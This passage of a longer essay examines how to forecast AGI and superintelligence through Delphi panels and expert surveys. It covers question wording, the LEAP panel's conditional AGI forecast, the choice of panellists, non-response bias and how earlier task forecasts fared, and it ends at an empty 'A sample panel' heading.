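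Kreling (1977), in *Should we trust the oracle?*, asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi to review their forecasts. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors were disillusioned with the project. Only eight years had passed, so the errors Kreling could see were mostly in near-term forecasts, which should have been the easiest.

The people who know a field best may be the most optimistic about it. Tichy's *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* examined a German Delphi from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998, in which respondents rated their own expertise. Those who gave themselves the top rating tended to be too optimistic. Tichy attributes this to their involvement in the work and to their underestimating how hard it is to turn a technology into something people use. This fits the Japanese experience of the gap between a technique that works and one in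 general use. Tichy still thought self-rating an acceptable way to select experts, but a panel made up only of the top group would have given dates that were too early.

### Forecasts made without Delphi

Testing whether Delphi contributed to Japan's 70% would require forecasts of the same events made by another method. Nobody has those, but there are some rough comparisons. In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. They did not use a Delphi panel. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright later had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45% were judged accurate. The best included business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and the worst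 included human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser infers that they must have thought the items on it more than 83% likely, not just that each had a good chance, because they also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" items. They called those even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means each had a chance of between 17% and 83%. If Muehlhauser is right, they were hugely overconfident about the main list.

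The 70% success rate for the Japanese Delphi forecasts is not directly comparable with the 45% rate for Kahn and Wiener's. The Japanese figure includes partial successes, while Albright's panel counted an item as a success only if its average mark was good. If only complete successes count, the Japanese rate falls to 18%. Kahn and Wiener's innovations also had 33 years to arrive, whereas the Japanese judges allowed about 20. Albright's experts disagreed most about vague items, such as new techniques for keeping fit, and the Japanese judges had the same difficulty.

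*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) compares forecasts made by many methods. Expert forecasts had the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates. Only the method and the length of time ahead made a statistically significant difference to overall accuracy, and shorter-term forecasts were more accurate.

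The finding is weaker evidence of experts' skill than it seems, because the share of forecast events that happen depends on which events the forecasters choose. Experts who write their own questions can raise that share by choosing developments that already look feasible, as RAND's science panel did in 1964. A fairer test of whether experts can predict which events will happen would include events that other people proposed and that never happened, and check whether the experts gave them lower probabilities.

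Fye et al. also found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, unlike the 1969 Delphi that Kreling followed up and the 1964 forecasts of moon bases and Mars landings. Those two studies date from a period of unusual confidence in technology, which may partly explain the difference. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, though nothing in the data explained why. Japan's judges likewise found a high share of complete successes in information technology. Both results come from forecasts about many separate products and services, which arrive often enough for forecasters to learn how long they usually take.

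## Wording a question about machine superintelligence

The judges of Japan's Delphi forecasts often struggled to decide whether a fairly ordinary technology had arrived, and the singularity would be much harder to judge. Suppose a panellist answers 2035 to the question "When will the singularity happen?" In 2036 one judge might decide that it has happened, because AI systems write most of the code for their successors. Another might decide that it has not, because the economy is still growing at its usual rate. The question doesn't define the singularity, so nobody could score the forecast.

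A question that judges can score describes an observable event, sets a date, and names who will decide whether the event has happened. It also needs a way for panellists to answer that the event will never happen. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a one-round survey from 2012 and 2013 in which respondents gave the years by which a certain kind of machine would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, or ticked a box marked "never". Of 170 people, two ticked the box for 10%, seven for 50% and 28 for 90%. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages, apparently including the medians. They reported a median of 2075 for the 90% year, but if half of the other 142 people gave 2075 or earlier, those people made up only about 42% of all 170.

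### What the machine has to do

Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) because they feared that "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence" would link their questionnaire to particular groups and opinions. By their definition, a machine qualifies if it matches or beats a typical human in most professions. One expert wrote back that they could not say what a typical human was, and Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most working people do.

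Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used the same term for a much more demanding event. In October 2023 they asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked separately about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both questions, they told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

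The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked about AGI in April and May 2026. The table lists its criteria, as given in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), alongside the others.

| Term and survey | Work the machine must do | Standard | Cost limit | What counts as arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
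| HLMI, 2012–13 | Most human professions | A typical person | None | The machine exists |
| HLMI, 2023 | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Machines could do it |
| Full automation of labor, 2023 | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Machines could do it |
| AGI, LEAP 2026 | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile | Five times the cost of human labour | The system is on sale and most of the panel agrees that it is AGI |

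The HLMI dates from 2013 and 2023 therefore refer to two different events. A program that does office work very well but cannot control a robot could meet LEAP's definition, but not the 2023 definition of HLMI, which also covers plumbing and nursing. The 2023 definitions are also hard to apply, because a judge would have to decide what machines could do if somebody built them. LEAP's requirement that the system be on sale is easier to check, although it would delay the date if a company kept its best system to itself.

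LEAP's published summary also defines AGI, in a footnote, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This standard is higher than the 90th percentile, but a system could meet it while still failing in a few occupations. Panellists using different definitions would be forecasting different things.

Better definitions would not make experts agree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), concludes that differences in definition explain some, but far from all, of the disagreement about AGI dates. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

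### Every task and every occupation

The combined forecast from 2023 gave HLMI an even chance by 2047 and full automation of labor an even chance only by 2116, 69 years later. (These dates are often described as medians, but Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.) The gap was also more than 60 years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample. It is surprising because the two questions sound almost equivalent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could seemingly do every occupation.

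Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. They note that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents also had to date the automation of four occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, so they already had a very hard case in mind. The phrase "every task" in the HLMI question does not bring a particular case to mind, which may explain much of the gap.

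Even careful readers can misread a question. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but respondents were told to consider only feasibility. A respondent who misread the question the same way would give a later date.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) combined the answers to the questions about tasks and occupations into one forecast, with a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This makes sense if both questions describe the same event and the answers differ because of the wording. If respondents meant different things by tasks and occupations, 2073 is a poor answer to either question.

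The combined figures also depend on the method of averaging. Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, and Adamczewski took the median. The choice made a large difference, but Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median was better. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, the answers fell into two big clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty, so an average in the middle describes the views of very few respondents.

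### Asking for a year or a probability

A facilitator can ask for the year by which an event is 50% likely, or for the probability that it will happen by a given year. The answers should be consistent, so a panellist who says that HLMI is 50% likely by 2043 should also say 50% when asked for its probability by 2043.

Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording by randomly assigning respondents to one of two questions. Half gave the number of years until they thought the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group put the 50% date 17 years away, in about 2040, while the second put it 34 years away, in about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers. Adamczewski reports a similar gap in the raw answers. The median respondent asked when the chance would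 reach 50% said 20 years, but the median respondent asked for the chance within 20 years said only 30%.

One possible explanation is that asking for the year by which an event is 90% likely takes for granted that it will happen. Doubters can't answer 0%, as they could if asked for a probability, so they may give enormous numbers instead. When asked how long until full automation is 50% likely, respondents gave a median answer of 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years.

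Estimates of small probabilities can be even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the researchers showed them example odds of unlikely events.

A Delphi panel answers more than once, so the facilitator can check whether a question's wording affects the answers. If the first questionnaire asks when superintelligence will arrive, the next can ask each panellist for the probability that it will arrive by the year they gave. If a panellist's two answers conflict, the facilitator can send both back and ask which one they believe.

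### LEAP's forecast of AGI

LEAP allows for the answer "never" by splitting the question in two. In spring 2026 each panellist gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panel will agree that AGI exists, and then the year they expected this, assuming it happens. The experts' median probability was 80%. If it does happen, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The corresponding figures for superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, were 80% and 2047.

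It is easy to lose the condition. The heading that the Forecasting Research Institute put over this result gives 2050 as the experts' median date and leaves the condition out. But 2050 is the halfway point only among the futures in which AGI arrives this century. If *F*(*t*) is the probability of AGI by year *t* on that condition, the overall probability is

*P*(*t*) = 0.8 × *F*(*t*).

The overall probability is 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% when *F*(*t*) reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% the experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065, so linear interpolation gives a date of about 2057. Someone who read 2050 as the date with a 50% overall probability would be about seven years too early.

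The calculation is only approximate because it multiplies two medians that may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI this century at 95%, 80% and 30%, and the chance of its arriving by 2050, if it does arrive this century, at 20%, 50% and 90%. Multiplying the medians gives a 40% chance by 2050, but the experts' own overall probabilities are 19%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%. This sort of error arises when the sceptics think AGI will come soon or not at all. Multiplying the medians works if the experts who are most confident of AGI also expect it soonest. A facilitator can avoid the problem by multiplying each panellist's answers before taking the median.

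### Letting the panel judge

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a LEAP question on whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. For the answer to be yes, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, must report a solution. If people and AI worked on it together, five mathematicians then vote on whether the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been made without AI. The organisers decided never to score another question, on whether AI's impact would rank with that of electricity or agriculture, because they thought any verdict would be subjective. Instead, they offered $200 prizes for the best rationales.

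The AGI question falls between these two. It has no official record, so the panel will judge whether AGI has arrived. This makes the forecast scorable, but the forecast is then partly about how the panel will judge. An expert might think that AGI will exist by 2050 but that half the panel will still deny it.

An earlier LEAP question caused a dispute on this point. In 2025 panellists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. In the "rapid" one, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, and machines can finish years of research in days, weeks or months. Panellists estimated what percentage of the LEAP panel would choose each description as the best match in December 2030. The original report stated that the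 average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario.

In November 2025, Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the survey's slowest scenario already assumed a great deal of progress, which could pull answers towards faster change. Bouchard later added that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a facilitator asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree, so the correct answer will be close to 0% or 100%. A forecaster who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might therefore answer 100%.

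The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the arithmetic. Using figures like titotal's, take a panellist who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. The panellist expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it does not. The average vote to expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

The panellist believes the figure is 23%, but the best answer is 36% if the organisers scored answers by squared error, as titotal says they did, and 20% if they scored by absolute error. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question.

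The report's description of the result was corrected after criticism of its wording. It now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world is closest to the rapid scenario. The answers are still hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many panellists answered the question as written and how many gave their own probability of rapid progress.

The researchers defended asking about votes because judges in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and a vote gives the organisers something to score. One of them, Ezra Karger, also argued that the question separates a stubborn panellist's own view from the panel's. titotal replied that a single number cannot do this, because an answer of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. titotal suggested asking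 panellists for their own probability for each scenario and, separately, the probability that it will win the most votes. The AGI question of 2026 avoids part of the problem, because panellists gave the probability that a majority would agree, which either happens or does not.

The scenarios also combined kinds of progress that may advance at different rates. AI agents can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which meets or exceeds the software part of the slow scenario. If household robots lag behind, the voters of 2030 will have to decide for themselves how to weigh that lag against the progress in software.

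### Breaking the event into steps

Even a well-worded question about superintelligence may take decades to resolve. A facilitator can add questions about earlier steps, so that panellists find out within a year or two how accurate their forecasts of those steps are. AI speeding up AI research is probably the most useful step to ask about, since Good's intelligence explosion depends on it. Sarma and colleagues call it the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. They suggest that planners should reconsider long timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first condition would be fairly easy to check. To check the second, the facilitator would have to define "substantially" and find a judge with access to companies' internal records.

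Questions about published benchmarks are easier to word. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long the software tasks that AI can complete would take a human expert. In spring 2026 LEAP's median expert forecast that the longest task AI could complete with 80% reliability would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, about half of another survey of one-year forecasts concerned benchmarks related to AI research. Accurate benchmark forecasts do not prove that somebody can forecast superintelligence, but panellists whose one-year forecasts repeatedly underestimate progress have a reason to reconsider their longer-term ones.

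The remaining question is how soon superintelligence would follow human-level machines. Müller and Bostrom asked for the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Grace and colleagues asked about AI vastly better than humans at all professions, and got 10% and 60%. Müller and Bostrom concluded from their own figures that experts thought a fast takeoff, with superintelligence soon after HLMI, was unlikely.

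Judges could still disagree about whether a forecast worded with "greatly" or "vastly" had come true. Grace and colleagues used a more measurable threshold when they asked about an argument that AI could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. But respondents had to say how likely the argument was to be broadly correct, which nobody can score. A facilitator could instead ask for the probability that world economic output will double within two years at some point in the decade after the panel agrees that AGI exists. Economic statistics would show whether this had happened, although they might not reflect an intelligence explosion confined to laboratories.

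A facilitator cannot date superintelligence simply by adding panellists' estimates of the gap to the date of HLMI. If HLMI has an even chance of arriving by 2047, and superintelligence has a 60% chance of following within 30 years, then the chance of superintelligence by 2077 is at least 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. The true figure would be higher, because HLMI might arrive in 2055 and superintelligence follow ten years later. To work out how much higher, the facilitator would need to know each panellist's whole range of dates for HLMI and whether they expect a shorter gap if HLMI comes late.

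## Which experts to ask, and what each group has forecast

People know a great deal about chips, brains, economies and past inventions, but nobody has seen a superintelligence arrive, so a facilitator can't choose panellists by their record of predicting such events. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) asked which conditions let experts judge well and whether anyone forecasting AI works under them.

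### What expertise could mean here

According to the psychological research that Armstrong and Sotala drew on, experts do well when they repeat similar tasks, soon learn whether they were right, and can break a problem into parts. They do badly on one-off events and on subjects where experts disagree about what they are looking at. Feedback matters most, and a weather forecaster gets it within a day, while someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive may wait decades. Armstrong and Sotala found only one condition that clearly favours AI forecasters, which is that everybody expects some errors.

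They also suggested that experts could improve their forecasts by splitting the question into smaller ones, practising on related questions that resolve soon, or writing down their criteria as a simple model, which often predicts better than the experts' unaided judgement. Nobody is an expert on superintelligence, so a facilitator should look for experts on narrower questions, such as the growth of computing power or how long factories take to adopt a machine.

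Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished insight from "grind", meaning progress that comes from work and money. People can predict the timing of grind fairly well, as the steady improvement of computer chips shows. Their example of something whose timing nobody can predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They thought its age suggested that a proof was probably not close. A proof made with AI appeared in November 2026, 14 years after their paper.

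That supports their view that insight is hard to date, but it also blurs the distinction. If machines can find new ideas by trying far more approaches than people can, some progress that used to depend on insight may now depend on computing power, which is easier to forecast. Whether AI research works like this is one of the more useful questions a panel could discuss.

### The candidate groups

Machine-learning researchers know why present systems fail and what their colleagues are trying next, but long-range forecasting isn't part of their job. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent had worked in their area for five years, and only 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. Researchers gain money and prestige when the field looks promising, but forecasting a date that proves too early can embarrass them.

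AI researchers also seem to overrate the difficulty of their own work. In 2016, respondents who had studied in North America expected machines to be able to replace surgeons in 41 years and AI researchers in 124. Those who had studied in Asia said 31 and 109. When the 2023 survey asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the largest group of answers was jobs in computing and mathematics. Yet AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research.

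AGI researchers work on general intelligence directly, so they have usually thought harder about what is missing. But few people would choose that career if they believed the goal was impossible or centuries away, so the group excludes most doubters.

The staff of leading AI companies know about systems that the public has not seen, and about the budgets for the next ones. They also have the most to gain from predicting that AGI will come soon, since many hold shares and such predictions can attract investors. Confidentiality is a particular problem for them in a Delphi. An engineer who has seen a startling internal result can give an early date but not the reason for it, so the other panellists cannot examine the reasoning.

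Economists can help judge whether a singularity would show up in the economy, because they know how slowly firms reorganise around an invention and how a shortage of one input can hold up growth in everything else. Few of them stand to gain from forecasting one date over another. They often compare AI with electricity or the computer, which suits a technology that people have to adopt but may mislead them about one that improves itself.

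Neuroscientists' forecasts matter most if AGI will come from studying or copying the brain. In the 2012–13 survey by Müller and Bostrom, 42% of respondents thought that algorithms discovered by computational neuroscientists would be among the main contributors to high-level machine intelligence, yet only three of the 170 gave biology or neuroscience as their home discipline. In the AGI group, 46% thought that copying a whole brain into software would contribute, while none of the most-cited AI authors did. Neuroscientists could judge how feasible such copying is. They may also treat gaps in our understanding of the brain as limits on machines, although language models learned to write before anybody had worked out how the brain produces sentences.

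Historians of technology know how often inventors miss their schedules and how rarely a trend breaks suddenly. They have little stake in what the forecast turns out to be. They are probably biased towards expecting continuity, because no machine in the historical record could design its own successor.

Safety researchers have spent years studying the arguments about how fast machines might improve themselves. People who already expect powerful AI soon are more likely to enter the field, and its funding depends on others sharing the concern. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought a lot about AI causing human extinction gave it a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. Thinking about the risk may have raised their estimates, or people who were already worried may have thought about it more.

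Superforecasters know how to turn vague evidence into probabilities, and they have a reputation for accuracy to protect rather than a product or a theory. They earned that reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, where predicting little change is often a good answer. That habit could make them slow to accept a real break in the trend. They differ most from AI specialists on catastrophe. In a 2022 tournament, they put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%.

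### What the one-round surveys found

The British AI pioneer Donald Michie ran the earliest known poll in 1972. Müller and Bostrom reproduce his results for 67 British and American computer scientists. About 18% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 44% chose 50 years or more. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, organisers asked 123 people when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% said 50 years or more, and another 41% said never.

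Three years later, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel questioned 21 people at a conference on AGI and got much earlier dates. The group gave even odds of a machine passing the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a person in conversation, by 2040, and of one doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. The questionnaire was on paper and not anonymous, and nobody knows how many people declined it. The organisers emailed follow-up questions, and 18 of the 21 replied, but they did not show respondents the group's answers and ask them to revise their own.

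The table lists the main surveys since then. They use different definitions, as the last section explained, so a gap of a few years between two rows means little.

| Year | Who answered | Answers (share of those asked) | Date for an even chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | People at an AGI conference | 21 (unknown) | 2040 or 2045 |
| 2011 | People at a conference on machine intelligence | 35 (41%) | 2050 |
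| 2012–13 | Four groups | 170 (31%) | 2040 |
| 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 (21%) | 2061 |
| 2017 | AI authors | 200 (unknown) | 2061 |
| 2017 | Robotics experts | 101 (unknown) | 2065 |
| 2017 | Readers of an article about a poker program | 548 (unknown) | 2039 |
| 2018 | People at three AI conferences | 164 (40%) | 2043 for 90% of human tasks, 2068 for 99% |
| 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences as in 2016 | 524 (20%), of which 296 usable | 2060 |
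| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | 2060 |
| 2023 | Authors at six publication venues | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 |

Anders Sandberg and Bostrom ran the 2011 survey, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, ran the three 2017 polls. Grace and colleagues ran the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, and published the 2016 results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports the 2018 results, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the 2019 results.

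Müller and Bostrom's survey shows how much a forecast date can depend on who answers. They polled people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people from two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living AI authors.

| Group | Answers (response rate) | Even chance of HLMI | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
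| Philosophy and theory | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

Three of the four groups gave dates between 2048 and 2050, but the combined median is 2040 because the AGI group supplied 42% of the answers. The AGI group's size also skews the much-quoted 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years, which the other three groups put between 50% and 60%. If all four groups had been the same size, the combined date would probably have been later and the chance of superintelligence lower.

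Gruetzemacher and colleagues tested directly how the choice of conference affects forecasts. They recruited people at two mainstream conferences and at one on human-level AI, and compared the answers after allowing for job, region and sex. Attendees of the human-level AI conference gave dates that were about 30% to 55% closer, depending on the question. Their ranges were also narrower, so they were more confident.

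Where respondents took their first degree made an even larger difference in 2016. Those who had studied in Asia gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave it an even chance within 74. Citations and seniority did not predict people's timelines. Zhang and colleagues also found shorter timelines among people who had studied in Asia, and in 2023 the gap between them and everyone else was still 11 years. The reason for the gap is unclear, but a panel drawn only from American universities would represent only one side of it.

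Forecast dates have also shifted with AI news. The combined date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but after OpenAI released ChatGPT it fell to 2047, within 14 months of the 2022 survey. The larger sample does not explain the fall, because researchers from the two original conferences gave much the same answers in 2023 as those from the four added ones. Zhang and colleagues had already recontacted the 352 people surveyed in 2016 and could match 49 of them to their old answers. Those 49 had moved their even-chance date from 2062 to 2076, although a group that small could shift by 14 years by chance.

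In spring 2026, the median dates for AGI from the experts and the superforecasters on the LEAP panel were three years apart, assuming AGI arrives this century. Forecasts from respondents who had studied on different continents once differed by far more.

### People who do not answer

Most of the people these organisers invited did not reply, and their views may differ from those of the people who did. If 15% of those invited answer, and half of them expect HLMI by a certain date, the share of the whole group that expects it by then could be anywhere from 7.5%, if every non-respondent expects it later, to 92.5%, if every non-respondent expects it by then. Neither extreme is plausible, but the answers alone can't rule them out.

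Sceptics have a reason to ignore a questionnaire about superintelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that theirs was biased and a waste of time. Their invitation said that they would use the results in Bostrom's book on superintelligence, and the people who answered most readily had attended conferences they organised or hosted. To find out what non-respondents thought, they picked 28 at random and pressed them by email. Three answered. The two most-cited authors among them expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the third person expected it 55 years later. Three replies are too few to show what non-respondents thought, and people who answer a fourth request may still differ from those who don't.

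Larger surveys have used public career information to compare respondents with non-respondents. In 2016, respondents had fewer citations on average than non-respondents (about 2,700 against 4,500) and had spent less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1). In 2023, people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person invited. The largest survey of AI researchers therefore underrepresented the people closest to the most advanced systems.

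Grace and colleagues took sensible precautions against a biased sample. They offered respondents $50, after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate, and their invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress. Few respondents had thought a great deal about HLMI, so enthusiasts evidently did not dominate the survey. Citations and time in the field made no significant difference to respondents' dates for HLMI, which suggests that adjusting the sample for them would change the forecasts little. But this assumes that senior researchers who answered resemble those who didn't, and companies' confidentiality rules could keep the best-informed people from answering.

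### How the task forecasts fared

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents also forecast when AI would be able to do particular tasks. For many of these tasks, the forecast date has passed or AI did the task sooner. The table lists nine of the 32 tasks from 2016, all with fairly clear outcomes, and the year by which the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do each one.

| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Outcome |
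|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by 2023 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room as well as a person | 2024 | 2022 |
| Write simple Python programs from a description and examples | 2024 | 2021 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020, or not by 2023 |
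| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals | 2059 | 2026 |

The writer Scott Alexander graded the whole list in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and most of the verdicts up to 2023 are his. The two Atari verdicts conflict because Zhang and colleagues counted a program that beat a standard human benchmark in 2020, and Alexander did not.

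Alexander was impressed by the 2016 forecasts, which he judged too early on six tasks and too late on six. He singled out the school essay forecast of 2023 as exactly right. That date was the median of individual answers. The published forecast, made by averaging everyone's probability curves, was 2026, still only three years off.

He thought the 2022 forecasts were much worse. AI had already done nine of the tasks by the time he wrote, all earlier than forecast. That count is limited evidence, because the earliest date on his list was 2024, so no forecast could yet have proved too early. The stronger evidence is that eight of the nine fell outside the range respondents had considered 90% likely, and that ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, could do five tasks they had placed four to ten years away. They also gave 2027 as the date for winning at poker, which a program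 had done in 2019.

Alexander's explanation is that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the date. Respondents in both 2016 and 2022 put moderately hard tasks five to ten years ahead, though by 2022 some of those tasks were months away. The forecast dates typically moved three years later between the two surveys, whereas they would have moved six if everyone had still put tasks the same number of years ahead.

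Mathematics produced the largest errors. The 2016 respondents put AI success in the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, 34 years away. By 2022 the median had moved to 2027, which was close: in November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 paper. The median for publishable theorems also moved much earlier, to 2037, but was still about a decade too late. In 2023, respondents still expected a machine to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove such theorems or solve a famous open problem. The Riemann hypothesis was proved three years later. That year OpenAI also released a computer-checked AI proof that a basic theory of the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined, which is half of another famous problem. The survey's wording required the machine to work alone, so whether these proofs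 qualify may depend on how much people contributed, but the 2016 forecast for theorems was wrong by decades on any reasonable reading.

Respondents did better on software. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that AI could build a website that handles payments by 2028, and coding agents that finish day-long jobs can already do this. Progress on physical work has been slower. AI managed laundry later than forecast, and wiring a new house, which the 2023 respondents put more than ten years away, still looks a long way off.

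Nine hand-picked tasks are too few to measure a general bias. Still, the experts' biggest misses were on research, where they expected slow progress, and an intelligence explosion would depend on AI's ability to do research. A panel that judges AI by how well robots do laundry could also underestimate how soon AI will be able to do research.

### Whether experts and non-experts looked alike

Armstrong and Sotala are best known for concluding that experts' predictions about AI were no better than non-experts'. They used a database of 257 predictions made since the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level machines, and Armstrong reduced each of those to a single year. Of the 62 they labeled expert, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the other 33. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern.

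It also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and did not find that pattern. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise, only one for how each prediction had been reached, in which exactly 62 entries read "expert authority". That label seems to have covered both experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had said. An AI researcher who offered a model or an argument was therefore counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good were counted in both groups because they had made several predictions and justified only some of them. Sotala (2016), in a post also called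 *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error and attributed it to a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about what the data meant. He pointed out that Grace could find it only because they had published the data.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
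| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups no longer look alike. AGI researchers resemble futurists, and outsiders are much more doubtful. The percentages are rough because each group is small and Grace did not have time to reclassify everyone. Armstrong thought that every group except the outsiders still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

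Walsh's polls suggest the opposite about outsiders. His 548 non-experts expected human-level machines by 2039, more than 20 years earlier than the AI and robotics experts did. Both results may be right about the people they cover, since neither non-experts nor experts are a single group with one opinion. Walsh's non-experts had been reading about a program that beat professional poker players, while someone who publishes a prediction as a philosopher or critic may do so because they think AI is impossible.

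The correction removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference to the dates people predict. It doesn't show that experts' dates are more accurate, since none of the predicted events has happened. Two of the paper's other findings still hold. Predictions by informed people often differ by 50 years, so most of them must be badly wrong, and almost nobody who makes a prediction gets feedback on it.

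### A sample panel

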